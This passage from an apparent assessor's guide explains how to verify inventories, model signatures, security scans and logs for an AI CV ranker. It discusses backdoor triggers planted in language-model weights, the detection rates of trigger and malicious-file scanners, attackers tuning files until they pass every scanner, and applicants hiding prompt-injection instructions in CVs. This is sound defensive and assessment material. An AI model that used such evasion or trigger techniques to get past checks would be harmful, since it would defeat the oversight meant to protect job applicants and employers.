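The assessor first has to confirm that the inventory describes the product on sale. To do this, the assessor takes the files from the deployed build, computes their hashes independently and compares them with the listed values. A match shows that a file is identical to the one the author listed. A mismatch could mean tampering, a later update or a carelessly compiled inventory.

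Inventories may be compiled carelessly. *A Large Scale Empirical Analysis on the Adherence Gap* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that tools using the same algorithm recorded different hashes for what appeared to be the same file. In one project, a tool listed three hashes under a single filename. The researchers attribute this to the lack of a common rule for naming files and of clear instructions for reproducing the hashes. An assessor can avoid much of this confusion by asking for full file paths.

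CISA lets inventory authors leave out files that are not code, but they may include configuration files that matter for security. The ranker's system prompt is such a file. Neither CISA nor the G7 group has a separate element for system prompts, so the assessor should ask the company to add the prompt and its hash.

### Regenerating the list and sampling components

The next check is to regenerate the list. The provider's own tool, with the same version and settings, should reproduce the provider's list. A different tool may reveal omissions, but its list will rarely match the provider's.

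Wang and colleagues ran six tools on 3,287 software projects and analysed 55,444 SBOMs from two rounds, in October 2024 and October 2025. In the first round, pairs of tools agreed on an average of 7.84% of packages for projects in C and C++, 10.09% for Python and 12.77% for Java. All three averages were lower a year later. The old and new versions of the same tool agreed on only about half of the packages.

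These averages hide differences in quality between the tools. One of the six found none of the packages in a test set of 100 Python projects, which lowers the average of every pair it belongs to, while the best pair agreed on 63.9% of Java packages. In *Beyond Compliance*, Bhuiyan, Besbes and colleagues (2026) studied 10,000 popular projects and found much closer agreement between GitHub's and Microsoft's tools, which agreed on about 75% of components in JavaScript projects. That comparison ignored version numbers, which makes agreement easier. Disagreement between two tools is therefore poor evidence that a provider has hidden something, but it gives the assessor a list of components to ask about.

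Two tools can also agree on a list that is wrong. To measure accuracy, Bhuiyan and colleagues worked out the actual dependencies of 600 projects, 200 in each of three languages, and compared them with the tools' lists. The table gives the results for the tool that found the largest share of those dependencies in each language.

| Language and tool | Share of listed components that were real | Share of real components listed | Correct version, among components correctly listed |
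|---|---|---|---|
| Python, Microsoft | 44.4% | 66.4% | 69.8% |
| Java, Microsoft | 79.3% | 98.4% | 95.6% |
| JavaScript, GitHub | 88.2% | 86.7% | 90.4% |

The JavaScript figures probably make the tools look better than they are, because the researchers chose only projects with lockfiles. *Mind the Gap* (2026), a study of tools for JavaScript and Rust, found that the tools disagree more when a project has no lockfile, and that a tool may then return an empty SBOM. It warns that publishers will rely on these tools to comply with the Cyber Resilience Act and may be unable to detect the errors.

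The Python figures are the most worrying for AI products, because many of them use Python. Even the best tool missed a third of the real components. In the smaller Python test by Wang and colleagues, the best tool found 58.5% of packages and produced a usable list for only 36 of the 100 projects. In explaining one of its 2026 changes, CISA writes that "recipients can expect SBOM data to be accurate". These studies do not support that expectation for lists taken straight from a tool. They also weaken any conclusion that a product is safe because a component is absent from its list.

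A missing version number causes a different problem, because the user can't tell which known vulnerabilities apply. When Bhuiyan and colleagues looked up version 77.0.3 of the Python package setuptools in a public database, they found two known vulnerabilities. Without the version, the same search returned six. Scanners that use the inventory to look up vulnerabilities automatically have the same problem.

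An assessor can directly estimate how much is missing from the SBOM by sampling components from the build. Sampling from the provider's list can reveal false entries but not omissions. For Python, the assessor can install the product in a clean environment and have the package manager list everything it finds there, which is how Bhuiyan and colleagues established the real dependencies. If the assessor picks 60 components at random from the package manager's output and finds all of them in the SBOM, the share missing is below 5%, at 95% confidence.

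Random sampling treats every component as equally important, so the assessor should also check each one that handles material from strangers. In the ranker, these are the PDF parser, the filter and the language model. *Software Bill of Materials in Software Supply Chain Security* (2025), a literature review, reports research showing that attackers can manipulate an SBOM by writing package files that confuse the tools reading them. To guard against this, the assessor should also use a second tool that examines the finished program, since it doesn't depend on those files.

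### Gaps in AI inventories

Inventories of models and datasets have a different weakness, in that their entries often contain little information. In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) generated inventories for 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads each on Hugging Face, a public model repository. The tool they used gave the inventories an average completeness score of 54.31 out of 100.

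Every inventory had all the fields that the file format requires, so all of them would have passed an automatic format check. Only 39.35% named any dataset, 16.74% gave technical limitations and 9.76% had a safety-risk assessment. Almost all contained a description, but only 211 (0.22%) had one that was more than placeholder text. Wang and colleagues call the same problem in ordinary SBOMs an "illusion of completeness".

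The tool itself partly explains the low scores. Several fields, including intended use, were empty in all 97,940 inventories, although at least one publisher had probably written something about them. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that the tool's extraction method may affect which fields appear. The low scores are good evidence that automatically generated inventories contain little information, but weaker evidence that publishers document nothing.

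Providers can compile fuller inventories for models they train themselves. *AIGen* (2026) describes a tool that collects information during training and uses a language model to write the inventory. Its developers rated 91% of 124 fields as perfect or good, but they tested only eight projects. For models trained by others, *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025) reports a trial at a large software company in which automated collection filled 40% of the fields. An assessor of the CV ranker should therefore expect a fuller record of the company's own training on hiring decisions than of the language model it downloaded.

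### Tracing each model to its source

The ranker's inventory names a parent model, and the assessor has to check whether the name is right. Publishers on Hugging Face can name the parent in a "base model" field, but *modelDNA* (2026) describes the field as optional, unverified and frequently absent. The paper cites an earlier measurement in which more than 60% of models on the site had no documented parent.

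The free text that accompanies a model sometimes helps identify its parent model. *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark* (2026) tested a simple program that extracts model names from this text, and the correct parent was among the names in 54.3% of 2,055 cases. The researchers already knew the parent in every case, so the success rate may be lower for poorly documented models. The text is also the publisher's own statement, and *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (2026) found that developers who check a base model rely on metadata and reputation rather than technical inspection.

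Technical inspection is possible because a model's parameters, or weights, retain traces of the model it was built from. *modelDNA* compares samples of the weights and cites at least ten papers that found such traces remain after further training, merging or compression. In September 2024, a developer marketed a model called Reflection-70B as a breakthrough built on an existing model, but outsiders compared the weights and found that the claims did not hold up. A similar comparison could support the company's statement about which model it used to build the ranker.

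A hash alone cannot show that the finished ranker was built from the published base model. Training changes the weights, so the ranker's hash will never match the publisher's. The company should keep the original download, so that the assessor can compare its hash with the publisher's, and a training record that connects the download to the finished model.

### Verifying signatures

A publisher can sign a model so that others can check where it came from. *Sentry* (2025) explains how this works in Sigstore, a widely used signing framework. The signer proves their identity through an online login, Sigstore attaches a digital signature to the files, and a public log records both. Anyone who downloads the files can check them against the signature and the log.

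The OpenSSF Model Signing specification applies this method to AI by signing the hashes of all the files in a model's directory. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) reports that NVIDIA signs the models in its catalogue this way, but that operators have to arrange the signature check when they load a model. Because a signature protects against a swapped file only if someone checks it, an assessor should ask for a record that the company verified the signature, and when.

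If a model has been compressed after signing, an assessor may be unable to confirm that the model in use came from the signed one. Many operators run a quantised model, which stores each weight with fewer bits to save memory, and a third party often does the compression. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) examined 198 of the most downloaded repositories of models in GGUF, a common format for quantised models. None recorded enough information for an outsider to repeat the compression and get an identical file.

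This is partly because the format has no field for the software environment used to make the file. In a trial on four repositories, Liu and Tsai could reproduce seven of eight files exactly on ordinary PC processors after supplying the missing compiler setting and, for some models, the compression recipe for individual parts. The main obstacle is poor documentation, which the company can overcome by doing its own compression and recording how.

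Signing the quantised file does not rule out a backdoor, because a dishonest party can sign a file that contains one. The author's signature on an SBOM has the same limit. CISA explains that the signature shows who issued the list and that nobody has changed it since, but leaves accuracy and completeness outside the scope of the minimum elements.

### Hosted models and outside services

A provider that uses a model over the internet has no file to hash. CISA tells SBOM authors to mark the hash as unknown when they cannot access the component. The G7 group asks for a description of data flows, including the interfaces of external services. CISA acknowledges that online services change so often that a new SBOM for every change might overwhelm both sides.

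Suppose the ranker sends scanned CVs to an outside text-recognition service. The inventory should name the service, its operator, the version and the data it receives. The assessor can check for undeclared services by running the ranker on test CVs and recording its outgoing connections. The version is harder to check. The best available evidence may be a contract in which the operator agrees to keep a named version fixed and announce changes, together with the results from a set of test documents that the company resubmits regularly. Changes in those results would reveal some unannounced updates, but not all.

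### What a correct inventory can support

If the inventory passes these checks, it supports the claim that the build contains the listed components, and people can look up their known flaws. It does not establish how the components behave. A model with a planted trigger still has a valid hash, and its publisher may have signed it in good faith. Repeating the compression step would not expose the trigger either, because compressing a malicious model correctly reproduces the malicious model. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) similarly notes that poisoned training data may escape any check of the model alone.

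Defenders can reply that inventories are meant to speed up the response when somebody discovers a flaw, not to predict behaviour. CISA states that organisations with SBOMs respond significantly faster than those without, and ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, also expects shorter response times in its *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026). Morgan Lewis extend the argument to compromised models and tainted datasets, since a company needs to know which of its products use them.

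The argument is convincing, but neither agency gives measured response times, and the available evidence is indirect. Bhuiyan and colleagues found that GitHub's tool gave every component a standard identifier and that, in nearly all programming languages, its SBOMs matched more known vulnerabilities than those of the other tools. Good identifiers make automatic look-up easier. But some of the extra matches may come from searches without a version number, which return flaws that don't affect the product. If the SBOM omits a vulnerable component, the look-up wrongly shows the product as unaffected, and the company may respond more slowly than if it had no list and searched the product itself.

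An assessor can test the benefit by picking a recently announced flaw in a PDF library and timing how long the company takes to say which versions of the ranker contain it and which employers use those versions. The assessor then checks the answer against the builds. A fast and correct answer is better evidence of readiness than an SBOM that looks complete.

An accurate inventory does not show whether an applicant can cheat the ranker. Even if it correctly lists the base model, the PDF parser and the filter, and every hash matches, it will not list an instruction hidden in an applicant's CV, because the instruction is not a component and did not exist when the company made the inventory. The company can declare its filter under the G7 element for controls against prompt injection, but the entry shows only that the company has a filter.

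The inventory can still help the assessor plan the attack test. The parser determines whether white text reaches the model, and the parser's hash shows whether customers still use the tested version.

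## Reading scan results

With an accurate inventory, a company can look up known flaws in the listed components. The assessor usually receives the results as a scan report, but companies use the word "scan" for at least four procedures. If the CV ranker's file contains a page headed "AI security scan: no issues found", the assessor has to find out which procedure the company ran, because a clean result from one doesn't rule out the problems the others are designed to detect.

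### Four procedures called a scan

A scan for software flaws compares the names and versions of a product's components with public databases of known vulnerabilities. It usually does not check whether an attacker could reach those flaws in the product.

A model-file scan looks for malicious code in the file that stores the model. Some formats, notably Python's pickle, contain instructions for rebuilding the model, and an attacker can add instructions that run when somebody loads the file. Safer formats such as Safetensors store only data. If the company downloaded its language model in such a format, a clean file scan was almost certain, so it adds little evidence. But pickle is still common. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) found it in 9.3% of 10,023 popular Hugging Face repositories created in the year to June 2026.

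A trigger scan looks for planted behaviour, such as the ranker giving a top score to any CV that contains a certain phrase. Training encodes that behaviour in the model's weights, so the file can contain a trigger without any malicious code.

An automated prompt run sends a set of prewritten attack prompts to the system. A program, often another language model, then judges which succeeded.

| Scan | What it inspects | What a clean report means | What the ranker could still contain |
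|---|---|---|---|
| Known software flaws | Component names and versions | No listed component matched a flaw in the database on that date | A vulnerable PDF library missing from the inventory |
| Malicious code in model files | The file, or the computer's activity while the model loads and runs | The tool recognised no harmful code or action | A trigger phrase in the weights |
| Planted triggers | The weights, or the model's outputs | The search found no trigger of the types it can detect | A trigger of another type |
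| Stock attack prompts | Responses to a fixed list of prompts | The judging program counted no successes in those runs | A weakness to an instruction that is not on the list |

The file and trigger scans address attacks by whoever prepared the downloaded model, and the software-flaw scan mainly addresses attacks by intruders. Only the prompt run resembles an attack by a job applicant. The resemblance may be slight, because many stock prompts imitate a user typing into a chatbot and may never pass through the ranker's file converter and filter.

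### Checking the report

A scan report should name the tool, its version, the date of the scan and the date of the database or detection rules. It should also give the hash of each scanned file, so the assessor can confirm that the company scanned the build it sells.

The scope needs to list the files that the tool skipped or could not read. Otherwise, a reader can mistake a missing result for a clean one. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) describes malicious test files that Hugging Face labelled "Safe" even though none of its scanners supported their format.

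Settings can change a result as much as the choice of tool. Qin and colleagues' scanner uses a language model to judge whether a file's instructions are harmful. With its default model it missed none of 92 malicious files, but with a smaller one, GPT-4.1-nano, it missed 24. Most of those misses were probably less serious than they appear, since the researchers describe them as obvious demonstrations, such as files that only print a message. Even so, two companies could truthfully report using the same scanner after running quite different tests.

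Most scanning tools let users suppress findings, often for good reason. For example, a system may include a library with a flaw in a function that the system never calls. The assessor should ask for the full suppression list, with a reason, a responsible person and an expiry date for each entry, then rerun the scan with the suppressions turned off. Findings that nobody has suppressed or fixed also need an explanation, because a scan with no critical issues may still have 300 less serious ones that nobody has reviewed.

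The most informative check is a trial with planted defects. AESIA advises providers to review periodically whether their security controls are effective, and a trial of this kind does so for a scanner. The assessor plants defects in an isolated copy of the product without telling the person who runs the scan. Each procedure needs its own defects:

- For a software-flaw scan, an outdated library with a published vulnerability.
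- For a file scan, test files from a published research collection.
- For a trigger scan, a copy of the ranker that the company has trained to respond to a harmless phrase of the assessor's choosing.
- For a prompt run, a copy with the filter switched off, to see whether the judging program notices successes when they occur.

As with the attack trials on the ranker, a scanner that finds all 20 planted defects could still have a miss rate of about 14%. A defect can also be too harmless to serve as a test. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (Ali and Case, 2026) describes ModelShield, a tool that loads and runs a model and watches what the computer does. It looks for harmful actions, so it will not flag a file that only prints a greeting. It missed 37 of 84 files in a collection of malicious models, but 23 of the 37 did nothing harmful when run.

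### How accurate model-file scanners are

Ali and Case compared ModelShield with four scanners that read model files without running them. They did this first on the same research collection, which also has 252 harmless files, and then on 41 malicious models that ModelShield had found on Hugging Face in spring 2026.

| Scanner | Malicious test files caught (of 84) | Harmless test files flagged (of 252) | Malicious Hugging Face models caught (of 41) |
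|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 75 (89%) | 16 (6%) | 12 (29%) |
| PickleScan | 79 (94%) | 16 (6%) | 23 (56%) |
| Fickling | 2 (2%) | 252 (100%) | 33 (80%) |
| ModelAudit | 82 (98%) | 91 (36%) | 38 (93%) |
| ModelShield | 47 (56%) | 0 (0%) | 41 (100%) |

The last column favors ModelShield because the sample included only models that ModelShield had caught. Ali and Case therefore ran the other four tools on 10,000 models and inspected every model that any of them flagged. Eight of the 565 flagged models were malicious, and ModelShield had caught five of those eight. Nearly 99% of the flags were false alarms, a heavy burden for whoever investigates them.

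ModelScan and PickleScan caught a much smaller share of malicious models from the hub than from the research collection. A vendor may accurately quote a 94% catch rate from a standard test set even though its tool misses almost half of the malicious models people are currently uploading.

Fickling's results depend heavily on the test. It caught 2% of the malicious files in one of these trials and 80% in the other. Qin and colleagues, whose benchmark of 1,051 models includes most of the same research collection, report that it missed only 1.2% of the malicious files it could scan. Ali and Case attribute their 2% result to Fickling failing to read some formats and crashing on others. Differences in the version, the set-up or the treatment of crashes probably account for most of the gap.

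Counting unreadable files as misses can also lower a scanner's catch rate by several percentage points. Qin and colleagues report that ModelScan missed seven malicious files, a miss rate of 8.4%, which implies that it scanned 83 of the 92. If the nine unscanned files count as misses, its catch rate falls from about 92% to 83%. An assessor should use the lower figure unless the company refuses to load any file that its scanner cannot read.

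PickleScan also raised more false alarms in the benchmark by DITTO's developers than in the Ali and Case test, wrongly flagging 28.7% of the harmless models it scanned. DITTO, their own scanner, missed no malicious models and wrongly flagged 0.7% of the harmless ones. As with ModelShield, the scanner's developers ran the comparison, so an independent trial would be useful before an assessor relies on either figure.

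Attackers can evade these tools. Ali and Case tested 29 published evasion variants. ModelScan caught nine, PickleScan 14, Fickling 18 and ModelAudit 19, and five variants got past all four. ModelShield caught all 29, but the samples suited it because each was built to do something visibly harmful when it ran. Malicious models can also get past a platform's checks without evasion techniques. One model that gave a stranger remote control of the user's computer stayed on Hugging Face for three days without any of the site's scanners flagging it, and had been downloaded 108 times by then.

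### How accurate trigger scanners are

Trigger scanners have a harder task, because the evidence is spread across the weights and almost any text could be a language model's trigger. IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, ran a multi-year programme on the problem. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) compares the programme's two main approaches. Statistical analysis of the weights is quick and works best on small models when clean ones are available for comparison. Working backwards to reconstruct the trigger needs more computing power but was arguably the most successful approach in the programme's competitions. Methods that worked on images often failed on text, and the report treats large language models as an unsolved problem.

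Less than two weeks later, Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) announced research towards a practical scanner for language models. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Microsoft's scanner detected 36 of 41 models with planted triggers that produce a fixed output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. That is a good result, but with only 13 clean models, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 21%, at 95% confidence. The tested models had at most 14 billion parameters, and the scanner may miss triggers that vary or depend on context.

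*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) gives some support to that last concern. The scanner relies on traces of poisoned training examples appearing in text the model generates freely. The researchers tested this premise on a model whose trigger was a topic discussed in a certain tone, and only one of 512 generated texts was related to the trigger. The signal was therefore weak, but they did not run the complete scanner, so they did not show that it would fail. The ranker might pose a similar problem, because a trigger that lifts a CV by 30 places produces no fixed phrase for a scanner to recover.

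A scanner's false-alarm rate may not carry over to models that were trained differently. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) reports a detector that wrongly flagged two of six clean models. Both had been trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate (the size of each training step). After a correction, the detector flagged none of the six and still found every planted trigger in that trial. The company trained the ranker further with its own settings, so the assessor should ask whether anyone has tested the scanner on clean models trained with similar settings.

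The length of the search also matters, and a clean report that omits the number of iterations is close to worthless. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) tested a search that needs no access to the weights. Across six models, the search found a trigger in 2.16% of iterations, and it raised two false alarms in 1,185 iterations on clean models. If these rates applied independently to every iteration, ten iterations would expose a tampered model about 20% of the time and 100 iterations about 89%, but 100 iterations would also wrongly flag about 16% of clean models. These figures are rough because the rates differed between models.

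A trigger scan can also find a weakness that nobody planted. Reese and colleagues found that models often learn false shortcuts from their training data, and that attackers can exploit these "natural" trojans much like planted ones. If most past hires in the ranker's training data came from one college, that college's name might act as a trigger. The company should not dismiss such a finding as a false alarm just because nobody planted it.

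### What a clean result does to the odds

How much a clean scan should reassure an assessor depends on how common tampering is, how often the scanner catches it and how often the scanner flags clean models. Suppose that one model in 100 has been tampered with, and that the scanner catches 80% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. The figures are illustrative, though the two scanner rates are close to ModelScan's in the benchmark by Qin and colleagues. For 10,000 models, the expected results are:

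| | Tampered with | Clean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner flags the model | 80 | 495 | 575 |
| Scanner passes the model | 20 | 9,405 | 9,425 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Of the 9,425 models that pass, 20 are tampered with, so a clean scan lowers the probability of tampering from 1% to about 0.2%. A flag raises it to about 14%, which is high enough to justify an investigation but too low to accuse anyone of tampering.

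In general, if *p* is the probability of tampering before the scan, *d* the catch rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, the probability after a clean result is

*p*(1 − *d*) / [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)].

The catch rate of 80% assumes that attackers did not prepare for the scanner. In Ali and Case's threat model, the attacker can test a file against existing scanners before publishing it. This is realistic, because anyone can download the scanners. An attacker who keeps changing a file until it passes brings the catch rate for that file close to zero. If every attacker does this, all 100 tampered models pass along with the 9,405 clean ones, and the probability that a model was tampered with is still about 1% after a clean scan. If only half of the attackers do this, the catch rate is 40% and the probability falls to about 0.6%.

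A second scanner helps less than it would if its misses were unrelated to those of the first. In that case, another clean result would lower the probability from 0.2% to about 0.04%. But scanners often miss the same things, as the five variants that escaped all four tools show, and a prepared attacker can test against both scanners.

The starting figure of 1% is also a judgement. In their main survey, Ali and Case found 41 malicious models among 105,000 on Hugging Face, or about 0.04%, and they will have missed some. The starting figure should be higher for a model from an unknown account than for one with a verified signature from an established publisher.

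### How quickly a scan goes out of date

A scan for software flaws becomes outdated even if the product never changes, because researchers keep publishing flaws in old components. On 13 November 2026, the security firm VulnCheck counted 100,222 vulnerabilities published that year, as Cornelißen (2026) reports in *100.000 CVEs*. Another tracker, CVE.ICU, counted 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to people using AI to search for flaws.

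Monthly disclosures also rose during the year. Google's analysts counted 5,045 in January and 10,740 in August, according to Greig (2026), in *Google*. A scan of the ranker at the end of June would have predated more than 20,000 disclosures made by the end of August. Most of these concern products that have nothing to do with CVs, but the only way to find out whether any affect the ranker is to scan it again.

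Attackers use about 1.4% of these flaws by VulnCheck's count, which would be roughly 1,400 of this year's total. Google's analysts counted 141 exploited vulnerabilities in the first eight months, up from 127 in all of 2025, so the two organisations must be counting different things. If a company says it repairs exploited flaws first, the assessor should ask whose list it uses. The low share is a reason to set priorities, but it is not a reason to leave a flaw in the ranker's PDF parser, which constantly opens files from strangers.

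Scan results go out of date, so the assessor can have the company rescan the unchanged build with the current database. New findings are normal, and the time the company takes to deal with them is evidence too. Scans of model files also need repeating when the detection rules change, even if the file's hash is the same.

### Findings and repairs

Software flaws remain a risk until someone fixes them, although a long list of findings may indicate a thorough search. The AI company Anthropic launched Project Glasswing in April 2026 to find software vulnerabilities with its models, and it keeps a public ledger of flaws reported to open-source projects. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), a critical review by VulnCheck, counted 37,966 findings by 2 November, of which 217 were marked as fixed in the ledger. In the preceding eight weeks, the total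 had grown by 11,813 and the number of fixes by 15.

Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* that the public ledger listed 4,866 flaws as sent to the people who maintain the affected software and 1,654 entries as duplicates. The maintainer of curl, a widely used data-transfer tool, examined 34 reports and found that 19 were not vulnerabilities.

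Other counts are more favorable to Anthropic. In *Glasswing*, Cornelißen (2026) compared the review with Anthropic's dashboard. The dashboard lists 629 findings for which maintainers have published a fix, whether or not they replied to the report. The ledger also omits repairs that Anthropic's partners make to their own products. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, which may explain the sharp tone, but its individual figures are correct.

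The repair rate is 0.6% across all findings (217 of 37,966), or about 12% across those that Anthropic had reported to maintainers (629 of 5,087). The second is the fairer measure of how maintainers respond, since they cannot repair flaws they have not been told about. Even so, flaws have clearly been found faster than they have been fixed.

Anthropic's stated accuracy of 94.2% needs the same care. Cornelißen points out that it covers only the 6,376 findings that outside firms checked, about 17% of the total, and that it counts duplicates as valid. An assessor who reads "94% of our findings are genuine" in the ranker's file should ask how many findings were checked, who chose them and what counted as genuine.

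The assessor needs a record showing how each of the company's own findings went from discovery to a decision, and then to a repaired release that customers have installed. A patch in the company's code repository does not help an employer who still runs last year's version. The assessor can pick ten findings marked as fixed and rescan the deployed build for them.

### What a scan is good for

The file scanners that Qin and colleagues compared took less than five seconds per model on average, so the company can scan every download before anyone opens it and every release before it goes on sale. Scanning is worth doing even if a prepared attacker gets through, because it stops careless attackers and catches forgotten updates.

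A confirmed finding is stronger evidence than a clean report, because one working trigger disproves the claim that the model has none, while a clean scan only makes a trigger less likely, by an amount that depends on the attacker. The assessor should therefore record a clean result narrowly. For the ranker, the entry might state that a named version of a file scanner, with rules from 3 November, found no malicious code in the model file with a given hash, and that it found 18 of 20 planted test files. This result would not support the claim that an applicant reaches the shortlist in no more than 2% of trials, because the scan did not test how the model ranks CVs.

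## Reading logs, incident records and certificates

Inventories and scans describe the CV ranker's parts. Logs record what the whole ranker does in use, and incident records show how the company responded when something went wrong. Certificates and attestation reports give an outsider's judgement of the company's routines. This evidence can show whether anyone would notice an applicant who had fooled the ranker, but it doesn't measure how hard the ranker is to fool.

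### What the AI Act requires companies to record

The EU AI Act's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to allow the automatic recording of events in logs throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify when the system may present a risk or has changed substantially. They must also help the provider monitor the system after sale, and help deployers, the organisations that use the system (employers, in the ranker's case), monitor its operation.

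Article 12 lists specific fields only for remote biometric identification systems, which must log the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input data that led to a match and the people who verified the result. For the ranker, the company decides which events are relevant and the assessor judges that decision. A log of start-up times and crashes would count as an "automatic recording of events", but it would not help anyone find a manipulated ranking.

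Under Articles 19 and 26(6), providers and deployers must each keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless other law, most likely data protection law, provides otherwise. If the ranker runs on an employer's own servers, the company may hold no logs, so the assessor should ask how the company would obtain them after an attack.

### What AESIA's guide and the draft standards add

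AESIA's logging guide (2025) starts from the provider's list of risks. For each measure against a risk, the provider decides whether the measure needs a log entry as evidence and documents the decision. The guide also lists common log fields, including the time of each action, the user, the model version and settings, the inputs, the outputs and any alerts.

The guide's sample record for AESIA's employee-promotion system contains the users' actions, the candidates' profiles and scores, the decisions that followed and alerts about discriminatory patterns. This suits an investigation into discrimination, but the record lacks the model version and any sign of hostile input, which an investigation into an attack would need. Both could be recorded under the guide's general list.

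Two draft standards cover logging. The international draft ISO/IEC 24970 supplies the technical specification, and the European draft prEN 18229-1 connects it to the AI Act (Smith, 2026, *Two standards, one architecture*). Neither was final in June 2026.

The international draft, which CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) reproduces in part, lists potential attacks, adversarial attacks and unusual inputs among the events that trigger a log entry. A provider must explain and justify its criteria for deciding which events are relevant. According to the draft's introduction, developers cannot fully know what is important to log until the system is running, so an assessor should expect the list of logged events to change after release.

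The European draft, CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, defines traceability as the ability to reconstruct from the logs how the system was functioning, in enough detail to verify that it matched the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. Assessors can use this definition as a practical test. An event can also be an expected change that does not occur, such as a nightly log transfer that never arrives.

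Keeping logs for six months may not be enough under that draft. If harm is irreversible, the provider must keep them until someone can identify the harm and attribute it. An applicant who loses a job to someone who cheated has arguably suffered irreversible harm, because the employer has filled the post. The applicant may not hear about the cheating for a year.

One definition in the European draft could weaken the logging of attacks. It counts threats to the AI system as hazards only if they are themselves a source of harm, and two of the draft's five categories of events to log concern hazardous situations. The company might argue that it did not need to log an injection its filter blocked, since nobody was harmed. An assessor should not accept this, because another category covers events for post-market monitoring, and a run of blocked attempts may be the first sign that an applicant is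 looking for a way past the filter.

### Fields for investigating an attack

Suppose an employer notices that a candidate with no relevant experience ranked second out of 200. An investigator has to establish whether an instruction in the CV caused this, whether the same person tried other versions, and whether other vacancies are affected. The following fields would help.

| Field | Question it helps to answer |
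|---|---|
| Time, with time zone | In what order did things happen? |
| Vacancy, applicant account and upload route | Did one person submit many versions? |
| Digest of the uploaded file, and the file itself while the law permits | Did the same file appear elsewhere, and can the company rank it again? |
| Text passed to the model, and the filter's decision | Did the instruction get past the converter and the filter? |
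| Versions of the model, converter, filter and system prompt | Which configuration produced the score? |
| Score and position | How far did the CV rise? |
| Alert, and the person who handled it | Did anybody notice? |
| Recruiter's action | Did the manipulated ranking lead to an interview? |

Companies often leave the recruiter's action out of their logs. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs, versions and errors are not enough when people and AI systems work together, because many serious failures come from how people delegate and oversee. In the ranker's case, a better filter would not have helped if the recruiter saw a warning and interviewed the candidate anyway.

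CVs contain personal data, so the company cannot keep everything indefinitely. It could delete the original files after a set period and keep their hashes. An investigator could not rank a deleted CV again, but could use its hash to check whether a copy supplied by the employer is the file the ranker processed.

### Completeness, clocks and access

The assessor checks that the log is complete by comparing it with a count from another source. For example, the job portal might receive 10,000 CVs in a month when the ranker's log has entries for only 9,940. The other 60 may be duplicates or files that crashed the converter before it wrote an entry. The company needs to find out which, because hostile applicants can send malformed files on purpose.

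Logging can also stop without anyone noticing. The European Union (2024) requires financial firms to have measures that detect logging failures. Those rules do not bind a recruitment-software company, but they are a good model for an assessor's checks. The assessor can switch off logging in a test copy of the ranker and measure how long the company takes to react.

Logging can also fail because the log is full. In the international draft, CEN requires the technical documentation to specify how the system handles failures such as overloaded log memory. If new entries overwrite the oldest, an applicant could erase the traces of an attack by uploading thousands of harmless CVs. If the ranker stops working when the log is full, the same uploads would shut it down. The assessor should fill the log of a test copy to see which happens.

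Clocks need checking because the ranker's converter, filter and model may run on different machines. If one clock is two minutes fast, the log may show the model scoring a CV before the applicant uploaded it. The EU's financial rules require firms to synchronise their clocks with a documented, reliable reference. The international draft recommends a standard time format and entries in the order of the events, where technically feasible. An assessor can search the log for impossible sequences, then submit a test CV and compare the times each machine records for it. The assessor should also check entries from the hour that repeats when clocks go back in autumn, because local times recorded without a time zone are ambiguous during that hour.

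The company also has to restrict who can read, change and delete the log. Swiss rules set out by the FDPIC, Switzerland's data protection commissioner, require companies to keep certain logs for at least a year, separate from the system that processes the personal data. Only people who check data protection or security may see them. AESIA recommends recording the user, permission level, location and time whenever someone accesses the logs.

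AESIA's sample division of labour assigns record capture to an independent professional from outside development and administration. But it lets one system administrator both run the record system and manage its storage. An administrator with both jobs could delete an entry and hide the deletion. The assessor should obtain the list of accounts that can alter or delete entries, check it for former employees, and ask an administrator to try to delete an entry from a test copy.

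### Tampering and hash chains

Access rights reduce the chance of tampering, and a hash chain makes later tampering visible. Each log entry carries a digest calculated from its own content and the digest of the entry before it. If *eₙ* is the content of entry *n* and *H* is the function that calculates digests, the digest is

*dₙ* = *H*(*dₙ₋₁*, *eₙ*).

If somebody changes the filter's decision in entry 500 from "instruction found" to "clean", the entry no longer matches its stored digest. If they replace that digest too, the digest stored with entry 501 no longer matches, because it depends on the old one. In either case, anybody who recalculates the chain will find the mismatch.

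Someone who controls the entire log can avoid the break by recalculating every digest from entry 500 onwards. The company therefore needs to regularly store the latest digest where the log's administrators cannot change it, such as with an outside party or in write-once storage. An assessor can try several manipulations on a copy of the log and should expect these results.

| Manipulation | Chain alone | Chain with a later digest stored elsewhere |
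|---|---|---|
| Edit an entry | Visible | Visible |
| Delete an entry from the middle | Visible | Visible |
| Delete the last ten entries | Hidden | Visible |
| Edit an entry and recalculate all later digests | Hidden | Visible |
| Prevent the system from recording an event | Hidden | Hidden |
| Falsify the data before the system records it | Hidden | Hidden |

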